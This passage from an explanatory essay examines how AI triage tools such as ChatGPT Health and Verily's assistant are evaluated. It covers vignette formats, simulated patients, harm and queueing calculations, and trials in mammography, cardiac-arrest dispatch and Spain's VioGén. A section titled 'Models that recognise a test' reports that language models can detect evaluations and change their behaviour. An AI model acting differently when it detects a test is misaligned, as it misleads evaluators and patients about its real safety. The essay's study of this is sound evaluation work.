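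The variants did reveal a difference that a single version of each case would have hidden. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses when family or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 8 of 240 when they did not. Only 21 of these 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, so the remarks seem to have reduced the tool's stability more than its caution. Race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the data are compatible with an undertriage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

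Adding test results had a stranger effect in one case, about a 27-year-old man who had been thinking about taking an overdose. When the vignette gave only his symptoms and history, the tool displayed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood tests, which don't measure suicide risk, the banner never appeared. Finding such a fault requires comparing the two versions.

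### The same vignettes in four formats

The ChatGPT Health prompt told the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the result came from this format. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one variant of each of the 60 vignettes. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region.

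The test used three prompts: the original, the same wording without the restrictions, and a rewrite in a patient's own style that contained the same facts. The models answered the rewrite once in free text and once with a single letter. Two language models then converted each free-text answer into a letter.

| Wording of the case | Answer | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes | Answers within the accepted range, all 60 |
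|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original, restrictions removed | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 21% | 84% |

The format hardly affects overall accuracy, but undertriage on the four emergency vignettes ranges from 17% to 50% across formats. All the free-text answers that counted as undertriage had received a C. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin), get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to check. The two judging models scored the main recommendation, as instructed, and often recorded it as "a doctor within 24 to 48 hours".

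Forcing models to answer with a letter can also make them look less safe. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free-text runs. Both Claude models recommended it every time in either format. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation corrects models' triage errors, but the researchers withdrew that general claim after the larger experiment.

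They also acknowledge that each format produced a new answer. The models may have given different advice in different formats, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference in scores comes from the scoring method.

Neither paper refutes the other. The replication shows convincingly that 52% is not a stable property of AI models in general. It also raises doubts about the symptoms-only asthma vignette, where the six models usually chose C in every format. The physician who checked a sample of their answers did not share the original researchers' view that asthma patients like these needed an emergency department.

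But the format can't be the reason ChatGPT Health did poorly on the asthma vignette that included test results. With the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health, given the same prompt and case, answered C, and it chose the emergency department in only three of the 16 variants. According to the supplementary tables, the researchers' log listed a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, as the basis of the product. Whether the cause was the model or OpenAI's settings, this looks like a real weakness in the version the public was using in January 2026.

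### Advice with conditions attached

In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers made the level of care depend on information the model did not have, such as a blood sugar reading or whether chest tightness would return within four hours. Thirty-seven percent of the answers included at least one direct question to the patient. Whether such answers count as misses depends on who has to act on them.

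Suppose two people with early ketoacidosis both get the advice about checking blood sugar and ketones. One has no meter and is told to go to the emergency department, so the advice escalates the case. The other has a meter with old test strips, gets a falsely normal reading and goes to bed. A single letter cannot describe both outcomes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a longer test with the patient's replies written in advance, so that the model can ask its questions and evaluators can score where the conversation ends. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

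For some gatekeepers, though, a forced category is realistic. A tool that sorts requests for a GP practice has to put each one somewhere in the queue, so someone has to decide how it converts an answer like "urgent if the blood sugar is high" into a level of urgency. The safest rule is probably to assume the more urgent case until the patient has answered the question about blood sugar. Evaluators of such a tool should let it ask questions, then score the category it assigns.

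### OpenAI's reply and tests of newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse that the company welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The replication gives that objection some support. The spokesperson also said that the company keeps updating the model. The test should therefore be repeated after each update, which could fix the asthma failure or introduce a new one. The original team plans to evaluate updated versions and to extend its work to children, medication safety and languages other than English, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

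In July 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems. The chatbots answered in free text and undertriaged between 8% and 22% of the high-risk questions. These rates are well below 52%, but they aren't evidence of progress since January, because the questions, scoring and products all differ.

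The researchers also asked every question twice, in separate conversations. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers in 94% of cases and Grok 4.1 in 85%. A model that passes a vignette once may therefore fail it the next time, which matters because a patient usually gets only one answer.

### When patients have to describe their own symptoms

A vignette contains the facts that a triage nurse would have to extract from a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when ordinary people have to supply those facts. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o,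 Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than participants without a chatbot at choosing the level of care, and did worse at naming conditions.

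The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because participants left things out. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. Even when a correct suggestion appeared, many participants failed to pick it from among the wrong ones. Wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

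The participants' trouble choosing among suggestions matters less for a gatekeeper that assigns the level of care itself, but missing information matters just as much, because the gatekeeper closes the request based on whatever the patient typed. The three models are old, and participants were acting out an illness they did not have, which may have made them more careless or calmer than a worried patient. A better model would not necessarily solve the problem of missing information, because it cannot use a symptom the patient leaves out unless it asks.

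Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, argue that most tests begin after the difficult work of turning a patient's vague first message into a usable description of the problem is done. They call the distance between the two the "preformulation gap". Their four test cases open with misspelled, harmless-sounding messages. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, which together suggest ketoacidosis.

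Three models each handled the four cases once. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. A patient who stopped reading there would have left with advice about eating toast and bananas. A short instruction to ask about urgency before giving advice reduced the number of such conversations from 9 to none.

The instruction changed the order of the conversation more than its content. In another test, a simulated patient revealed facts only when asked, much like the Dutch undercover callers. The diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. An evaluator who checked only whether the model asked questions first would have recorded a clear improvement.

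Hua and colleagues tested too few cases to estimate a failure rate, but the models usually escalated once they had the decisive fact. The order of disclosure therefore matters a great deal in a planted case. A script that reveals the patient's diabetes in the third message, whatever the model asks, tests whether the model understands diabetes. Testing whether the model would have found out about the diabetes requires the patient to wait for the question.

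### Misses where the physicians disagreed

Verily tested its Personal Health Assistant with longer conversations and on a larger scale. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports 772 invented cases, in which a language model played the patient and gave information as the assistant asked for it. Up to five physicians judged each case without seeing the assistant's recommendation. They read the complete case as well as the conversation, so the test could detect misses caused by questions the assistant failed to ask.

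The assistant missed 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%), which exceeded its developers' limit of 5%. It could pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its miss rate lay below 5%, which allowed at most 11 misses. The developers had set this criterion in advance, so they could not relax it after seeing the result. The assistant recommended non-urgent follow-up in 27 of the missed cases and self-care in the other.

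Most of the misses were in cases where the physicians disagreed. The assistant missed 3 of the 312 cases that every physician judged urgent, or 1%. That leaves 25 misses among the other 94, or 27%. The developers reasonably describe the unanimous cases as clearer. But an evaluator who discarded the disputed cases to get a cleaner reference standard would have reported a 1% miss rate and excluded 25 of the 28 misses.

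Some of the 25 may not have been mistakes, since some of the physicians would have agreed with the assistant. When votes tied, the developers chose the more urgent level. Choosing the less urgent one instead gives an undertriage rate of 5.6%, which still fails the criterion.

Simulated patients are also a weak substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the results improved and corresponded only weakly to the human participants' results. Simulated patients tend to answer clearly and finish the conversation. The assistant's miss rate could well be higher with real patients who do neither.

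### Changing one detail in a real record

Evaluators can also add a single detail to a real case. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues that used emergency records from two American academic hospitals. The researchers paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later got worse. They asked several language models which patient to see first, then added one detail to the summary of the patient who got worse and asked again.

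Given neutral clinical information, the models chose the right patient much more often than chance. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department reversed a correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising phrases were more harmful than neutral phrases for the same facts, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

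The design combines the advantages of planted cases and outcome linkage. Hospital records showed which patients deteriorated, so the researchers didn't have to invent patients or hold a vote on who was more urgent. They changed only one detail, so they could attribute the reversal to it. But the highest figures come from the worst combinations of model and hospital, and choosing between two patients is easier to score than ranking a full waiting room.

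The frequent-visitor result is particularly worrying for telephone triage. Safety-netting means telling people to come back if they do not improve. Marincowitz and colleagues studied seriously ill NHS 111 callers and found that those who rang three or more times had four times the odds of a miss. A gatekeeper that gives frequent users lower priority would disadvantage people who had followed its advice to return. Operators could easily check for this by submitting the same request with and without a record of earlier contacts.

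### From test results to the number of real misses

A planted test can show what share of a certain kind of case a gatekeeper misses. To turn this into an overall miss rate, an evaluator also has to know how common each kind is among real patients in need:

share missed = sum over all kinds of case of (share of people in need × share of that kind missed)

ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 28 of 32 responses about asthma (88%), 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis (16%) and none about the textbook emergencies. If asthma attacks and ketoacidosis like those in the vignettes each made up 5% of real emergencies, and the tool handled all the rest as well as the textbook ones, it would miss about 5% of all emergencies. If each made up 25%, it would miss about 26%. The published 52% would be the real miss rate only if half of all emergencies were asthma attacks and the other half ketoacidosis.

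The same reasoning applies to the Dutch calls. Staff missed about nine in ten of the urgent planted cases, but the researchers had designed these cases so that one easily overlooked question decided the outcome. Many real callers mention the alarming fact at once. This helps explain why, in the review by Huibers and colleagues, telephone triage was safe in 46% of contacts with simulated high-risk patients but 97% of contacts with unselected real patients.

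Estimating how many patients are missed each month also requires the number of people in need. That number can come from a random audit or outcome linkage, but not from planted cases. Planted cases help measure performance on dangerous illnesses that are too rare for audits to measure well, since a sample of 2,000 closed requests may not include a single example.

### Cases that nobody thought to write

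Planted cases usually come from guidelines, protocols or the experience of the clinicians who write them. Verily's developers based theirs on a handbook of telephone triage protocols, and Ramaswamy and colleagues consulted guidelines for each scenario. If the people who built a gatekeeper relied on the same guidance, the test and the gatekeeper will have the same gaps, and a high score may mean only that both leave out the same unusual form of an illness.

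Operators can partly correct this by turning real misses into planted cases. The 75-year-old Danish woman whose heart attack felt like abdominal pain would make a good one, with variants that change her age, her description of the pain and whether she mentions breathlessness. Operators can add each confirmed miss from an audit, a complaint or a hospital record, then check that new versions of the gatekeeper do not repeat it. The collection still contains only the kinds of mistake that someone has already discovered, so a failure is stronger evidence that the gatekeeper is dangerous than a pass is that it is safe.

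### Models that recognise a test

The Dutch staff did not know which calls were tests, but a language model may be able to tell. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite research showing that large language models often detect when they are being evaluated and may then change their behaviour. A list of symptoms followed by four lettered options looks much more like an exam than like a message from a frightened patient. A model that becomes more cautious when it detects a test will have a higher sensitivity in the test than in use.

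Publishing test cases is good for science, but their answers can end up in the training data of later models. Both teams that worked with the 60 ChatGPT Health vignettes released them for others to use. A model trained on them could recommend the emergency department for that particular asthma patient without having become any better at recognising asthma attacks. Operators therefore need a supply of unpublished cases that they replace regularly.

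The best remedy is to copy the Dutch method and send planted cases through the same app or phone line that patients use. They should arrive at ordinary times and contain ordinary spelling mistakes. If the gatekeeper can read medical records, each invented patient also needs a plausible record, because an empty one would reveal the test. Someone outside the clinical team should keep a list of the planted cases and cancel any appointments booked for them as soon as the gatekeeper decides, so no real patient loses a place.

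An operator can also directly measure how recognizing a test affects the gatekeeper by submitting closely matched cases, with the same wording and form of answer, through the live service and in an open test. If the gatekeeper misses 10% of the cases in the open test and 25% in the live service, the operator should use the 25% figure and find out which cue made the difference. Equal results would be reassuring only if nothing in the live cases revealed that they were tests, and the operator can never be completely sure of that, since a model may respond to a cue that no human reader would notice.

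## When a missed case is a harm

When a gatekeeper misses a planted case, nobody suffers, because the patient does not exist. Real misses range from fatal ones to ones that change nothing, because the illness would have taken the same course whatever anyone did. Attention helps only if it changes what happens next, so the harm of a miss is a difference between two risks:

harm of a miss = risk of a bad outcome without prompt attention − risk with it

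Adding up this difference over all the missed cases gives the number of bad outcomes that prompt attention could be expected to prevent.

### Bad outcomes and preventable ones

Suppose a gatekeeper tells a woman with a sudden headache to take a painkiller, and she dies that night of a brain haemorrhage that no surgeon could have treated. She would have died either way, so the miss did not raise her risk of death, although a study using death records would count her among the gatekeeper's worst failures. The miss may still have deprived her of pain relief or time with her family, so whether it was a harm depends on which outcomes the evaluator includes.

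A man with chest pain gets the same advice and recovers at home. If 10% of people with his condition die without treatment and 3% die with it, the miss added seven percentage points to his risk of death. The decision would look correct in linked records because nothing bad happened to him. But if 100 men like him were missed, about seven more would die than if all were treated, so an operator that discovers his case should treat it as seriously as if he had died.

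An AI gatekeeper tells a girl with appendicitis to rest. Her parents ring again the next morning, and she has an operation that afternoon. Because she still gets treatment, the harm of the miss is the difference between having the operation a day late and having it on time. If the delay raises her risk of a burst appendix from 20% to 30%, the harm is that increase of ten percentage points.

The 250 people whom the hypothetical gatekeeper misses each month will include all these kinds of patient. With invented risks, the sum might look like this:

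| Missed people | Number | Risk without prompt attention | Risk with it | Preventable bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond help | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Seriously ill, with no treatment until much later | 40 | 25% | 5% | 8 |
| Back within a week and treated then | 150 | 6% | 4% | 3 |
| Sure to recover either way | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All | 250 | | | 11 |

Here an audit would show 250 misses and outcome linkage would show 39 bad outcomes, of which prompt attention would have prevented only 11. A second gatekeeper that missed just 100 people, all from the group with a 25% risk, would do nearly twice as much harm.

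Each patient either gets prompt attention or doesn't, so nobody can observe the same patient's risk both with and without it. Researchers can estimate the difference only by comparing similar groups of patients, ideally in a randomised trial.

### The old service as a baseline

An operator might object that the formula compares the gatekeeper with a service that attends to everyone promptly, which has never existed. Before the software, some people waited an hour on the phone, and others gave up, so no count of wrong decisions included them.

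Suppose the old service answered 80% of the 1,000 people in need each month, and its receptionists escalated 80% of those they spoke to, so 640 people got help. The hypothetical gatekeeper answers everyone and escalates 750. It judges individual requests slightly less well than the receptionists did, but 110 more people get help. On this view, it is absurd to blame the software for 250 omissions when the old service missed 360 people.

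The net figure leaves out who gained and who lost. The two services would not miss the same people:

| | Gatekeeper escalates | Gatekeeper misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old service would have helped | 550 | 90 |
| Old service would have missed | 200 | 160 |

The gatekeeper helps 200 people whom the old service would have failed, but it fails 90 whom the old service would have helped. Those 90 have lost help they would otherwise have had, and they are unlikely to accept the improved monthly total as a justification.

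Even the 160 may be worse off than before. Callers who can't get through know that nobody has assessed their problem, and may try again or go to a hospital. Self-care advice gives callers a reason to stop looking for help, and most seem to follow it. But we can't assume that unanswered callers find care elsewhere, since adults in Bradford who hung up on NHS 111 went to an emergency department less often than triaged callers.

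The old service can also be too easy a standard. If the money spent on the software could have paid for enough receptionists to answer every call, they would have helped 800 people, 50 more than the gatekeeper does. If the gatekeeper only had to beat the old service, a service that had neglected its phones for years would be allowed to run a poor one. The comparison with the old service also becomes harder to check every year after that service closes.

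### Doing harm and allowing it

Part of this disagreement comes from an older one in moral philosophy about whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Someone who holds a swimmer under water does harm, while someone who stays on the bank as the swimmer drowns allows it. Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify, and others deny that the distinction matters in itself. A gatekeeper that fails to escalate a heart attack did not cause it, so the gatekeeper seems only to allow the harm. If so, the operator can reasonably ask for credit for everyone the gatekeeper does help.

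But suppose a lifeguard is running towards the water, and a bystander calls out that the swimmer is only waving. Many people who accept the distinction would say that the bystander has done harm by turning back a rescue. Closing a request that a receptionist would have passed to a doctor is similar, so the 90 people in the table whose requests were closed this way have the strongest complaint. A receptionist would not have passed on the other 160 requests either, so those people's complaint is mainly about the reassurance.

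The old service is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to introduce the gatekeeper, provided the operator also considers other ways to spend the money. But improving on the old service does not excuse individual refusals. A hospital whose new operation saves more lives than the old one still has to answer to a patient whom a careless surgeon injures. Similarly, an operator that takes over the decision should investigate misses, tell the patients and repair what it can, even if there are fewer misses than before. Some misses will be nobody's fault, because the patient's first message gave no sign of danger and no reasonable question would have revealed one.

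### How extra escalations delay people in need

An operator who escalates more people to avoid misses also lengthens the queue, and under the harm formula, escalated patients benefit only when someone sees them.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have studied this problem in radiology, where software moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. Their simplest model, from *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), has one radiologist who reads scans in the order they arrive. It applies equally well to a clinician who sees escalated patients. Patients arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. The clinician can see an average of μ an hour, and the time each patient takes varies randomly. The fraction of time the clinician is busy is ρ = λ ÷ μ.

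On average, ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) patients are waiting or being seen. Dividing that number by the arrival rate gives the average time a patient spends there, and subtracting the consultation itself leaves the wait:

average wait = ρ ÷ [μ × (1 − ρ)]

For a clinician who can see six patients an hour, the waits are:

| Escalated patients an hour | Clinician's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
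| 4.5 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes |

A 20% increase, from 4.5 to 5.4 patients an hour, triples the wait. At six an hour, the queue keeps growing until people give up and leave. A patient who leaves untreated has also suffered an omission, although the gatekeeper's records show a correct escalation.

Suppose the hypothetical gatekeeper lowers its threshold and escalates 48,000 requests a month instead of 40,000, which raises each clinician's load from 4.5 patients an hour to 5.4. It now catches 800 people in need instead of 750. If seeing a clinician, even after a 90-minute wait, lowers the risk of serious harm by ten percentage points for each of the 50 extra people, the change prevents five cases of serious harm. But the 750 people it already caught now wait an hour longer. If that delay raises each person's risk by one percentage point, it causes 7.5 cases, so lowering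 the threshold does more harm than good.

The same change is worthwhile in a service with time to spare. If each clinician's load rises from 3 patients an hour to 3.6, the wait rises from 10 minutes to 15, and the delay causes fewer than one bad outcome a month. So no threshold is safe everywhere. For instance, whether the English ambulance line should have sent an ambulance to everyone depended on who else was waiting for one.

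### Putting urgent patients first

Services can reduce the damage by seeing the most urgent people first. Suppose a radiologist who can read six scans an hour receives 5.4 an hour, and software flags a third of them as urgent. The radiologist interrupts other work to read each flagged scan. By the same kind of calculation, the flagged scans wait about 4 minutes on average and the others 133. The software shortens the wait for flagged scans by lengthening it for the others, and the average over all the scans stays at 90 minutes, the same as without the software.

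If the software fails to flag an urgent scan, that patient waits 43 minutes longer than if the hospital had never installed it. The miss is therefore a harm even by the operator's preferred baseline, the old queue. In a quieter department that receives three scans an hour, a miss would add only about 4 minutes. Thompson and colleagues found that triage software saves flagged patients the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. Those are also the departments where a miss delays a patient the most.

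Patients can lose out even when the software works perfectly. The FDA has cleared more than 87 AI triage devices, most of which look for a single disease, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The researchers modelled departments that use several devices at once, with examples from brain imaging. In their model, the devices considerably shortened the wait for the conditions they looked for, but could substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent conditions. Ranking the flagged scans by disease urgency generally saved more time for patients with the top-ranked disease, but made patients with other time-sensitive conditions wait longer.

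An evaluator who tested each device separately would find good sensitivity and shorter waits, but would miss the harm to patients whose disease no device detects. Evaluators should therefore measure waiting times for every urgent condition.

### A modelled trade-off for emergency departments

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI and other digital triage, most of them in emergency departments. It projects that for every 10,000 emergency department visits, AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and cause 45 to 120 more needless escalations.

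These figures are modelled, not counted from 10,000 real visits with and without AI. The researchers applied error rates from individual studies to a hypothetical group of patients. If 5% of 10,000 patients are critically ill, for example, raising sensitivity by five percentage points means 25 fewer misses. If the system also wrongly escalates one more in every 100 of the other 9,500 patients, that adds 95 needless escalations. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, the researchers assumed a rate, typically between 5% and 10%.

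Each additional critical illness found comes with about one to ten needless escalations, depending on how the ends of the two ranges pair up. That trade looks attractive, but it is not by itself evidence that AI is better than a more cautious nurse, because any triage system misses fewer cases and raises more false alarms when someone lowers its threshold. Better evidence comes from four studies in which AI models ranked patients more accurately than conventional triage did, with an AUROC of 0.860 to 0.894 compared with 0.740 to 0.797. More accurate ranking makes it possible to miss fewer people without escalating more. However, Ashour and colleagues judged only one of 14 prediction-model studies to have a low risk of bias.

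The model also assumes that workload rises in proportion to the number of errors, but queues do not behave that way. This discrepancy hardly matters if a needless escalation only changes the order in which people are seen. In the radiology example, flagging another 1.6% of scans, which corresponds to the top of both ranges, would lengthen the wait for unflagged scans from 133 to 136 minutes. The discrepancy matters much more if each false alarm also takes up a resuscitation bay or a scanner in a department that is nearly full.

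A missed critical illness in an emergency department also differs from one on a helpline, because the patient is usually still in the building and the harm is mostly delay.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

A Swedish trial called MASAI measured the difference directly. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, a computer randomly assigned women, after their mammogram, to this standard double reading or to an AI group. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the AI system, which gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. These radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the system also marked suspicious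 areas.

The misses in such a trial show up later as interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last screening. Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, so not every one is a mistake. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier images. A randomised trial can compare its two groups without separating the missed cancers from the rest, because cancers that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both.

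The researchers had to decide in advance how large an increase in interval cancers they would accept in exchange for less work, and they chose 20%. They also planned an early check after 80,000 women and could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. At that check, the rate was 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without. The AI group had needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group.

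Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final result for 105,934 women:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% range 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore rules out an increase of more than 18%, which is within the 20% limit, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

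Sensitivity improved more clearly, but the improvement may not all be harm prevented. Going by the published rates, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group (roughly 338 compared with 262), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance could explain some of this gap, and the rest are probably cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or it may lead to treatment for tumours that would never have made the woman ill. At the early check, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and Lång and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overdiagnosis. If attention to such a tumour does more harm than good, the formula gives a negative number for the harm of missing it.

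MASAI is strong evidence about a mild form of gatekeeping. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI system decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. The trial also tested this triage together with marks on suspicious areas, which may have helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have been missed without a second reader.

Its data give some idea of what would happen if nobody read the low-risk examinations. Among 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, the single radiologist found six cancers, about one in 5,000. Leaving those examinations unread would have saved about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed those six cancers. There may have been more, because a radiologist who knows that the score is low may look less carefully.

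A Spanish trial tested a partly automated strategy in which radiologists did not read examinations that an AI system classified as low risk, with standard double reading as a safeguard. It covered 31,301 women and compared the two approaches in the same women, according to cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two approaches together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with the AI strategy and 24 only with standard reading. In 11 of those 24 cases, the system had classified the examination as low risk, so no radiologist in the AI strategy had looked at it.

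The researchers could count those 11 cancers because standard reading continued alongside the AI. If a screening programme used only the AI strategy, it would find 228 of the 252 cancers instead of 198, and the 11 would become silent omissions. The net gain is 30 women diagnosed, but 24 would lose a diagnosis they would have had under standard reading. The 252 exclude cancers that both approaches missed, so the trial also needs follow-up for interval cancers.

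### Alerts for cardiac arrest

In Copenhagen, software analyses emergency calls to 112 for signs that someone's heart has stopped. It turns speech into text and recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the software can alert the dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic who decides what help to send and can explain to the caller how to give chest compressions. In an earlier study of recorded calls, the software recognised 84.1% of arrests.

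*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the alerts helped. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls. When it flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. After exclusions, 654 calls about confirmed arrests remained.

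| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The true effect on recognition could plausibly range from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven. The researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement of ten points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised so many of these arrests that even perfect use of the software could have added only 9.5 points.

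The software had a sensitivity of 85.0% over all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. A test of the software alone would therefore have predicted a clear benefit that the trial did not find. Dispatchers had reasons to hesitate, because about 82% of the alerts they saw were false and, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software did not explain its predictions.

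Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, including the hidden ones. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. The calculation does not include anyone who would have waited longer while those ambulances were out.

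Recognising an arrest also does not always prevent harm. Some patients have been dead too long for compressions to help, and others have a bystander who starts them without instructions. The patient's heart restarted in 31.8% of cases with an alert and 28.9% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers randomised only calls that the software had flagged. This left out the arrests that it failed to flag, about 15% of the total, which matter most when evaluating a gatekeeper. If dispatchers came to rely on the alerts and listened less carefully when none appeared, they would recognise fewer of those arrests. The trial could not have detected this, because the dispatcher's screen looked the same in both groups during an unflagged call. To measure it, researchers would have to switch the software off for randomly chosen weeks or dispatchers, tell the dispatchers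 that it was off, and compare recognition of all arrests with the software on and off.

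## Gatekeepers outside medicine

Patients missed by a telephone service are unusually easy to find, because the service has a record of who called, serious harm usually appears in a hospital or death register, and patients can call again. Outcome linkage depends on the call records and the registers, and recontact rates depend on patients being able to call again. Random audits and planted cases need none of these, but an auditor must be able to recognise a miss from the file, and a planted case must look real.

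Elsewhere, one or more of the conditions often fail:

| Gatekeeper | Can evaluators trace the person? | Does the harm reach a record? | Can the person come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police risk scoring of domestic violence | Yes | Killings do, but most other violence does not | Yes, by reporting again |
| Child-protection hotline | Yes | Partly | Only if somebody else reports again |
| AI company's review of dangerous conversations | Often not | Yes, in police files the company does not see | No, because the people at risk know nothing about it |
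| Screening of job applicants | Yes | No | Yes, but often to the same software |

### Domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner, a police officer asks her questions and enters the answers into a program called VioGén. The program rates her risk of another assault as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme, and the rating helps determine what protection she gets. Officers can overrule the program, but they almost always accepted its ratings, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Spain's equality ministry, the Ministerio de Igualdad, says women with a negligible rating get the same police measures as anyone else who reports a crime, plus a new risk assessment every three months and protection if they need it.

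Santos Hermoso and González Álvarez, in *Homicidio de pareja en España (2007-2016)*, counted 602 women whose partners or former partners killed them in those ten years. Only 94 of the women had reported the man beforehand, so the other 508 never reached this gatekeeper. The researchers found a valid rating for 81 of the 94:

| Last rating | Women killed, 2007–2016 | Average active cases, 2013–2015 | Killings a year per 10,000 cases |
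|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 124 | 32 |
| Medium | 13 | 2,861 | 4.5 |
| Low | 24 | 13,200 | 1.8 |
| Negligible | 40 | 43,809 | 0.9 |

VioGén's ratings did separate women by risk. Women with a high rating were killed at about 35 times the yearly rate of women with a negligible one. The top three levels, medium and above, contained 5% of the cases and 17 of the 81 deaths, while a random 5% would have contained about four. But if a rating of medium or above counts as escalation, the sensitivity for killings was only 21%. The false omission rate was tiny, at about one killing a year for every 8,900 women with a low or negligible rating. These rates are rough, because the deaths and the caseload cover different years and police may have closed some of the women's cases before they were killed. Police protection may also have saved some women with higher ratings, in which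 case VioGén ranked women better than the table suggests.

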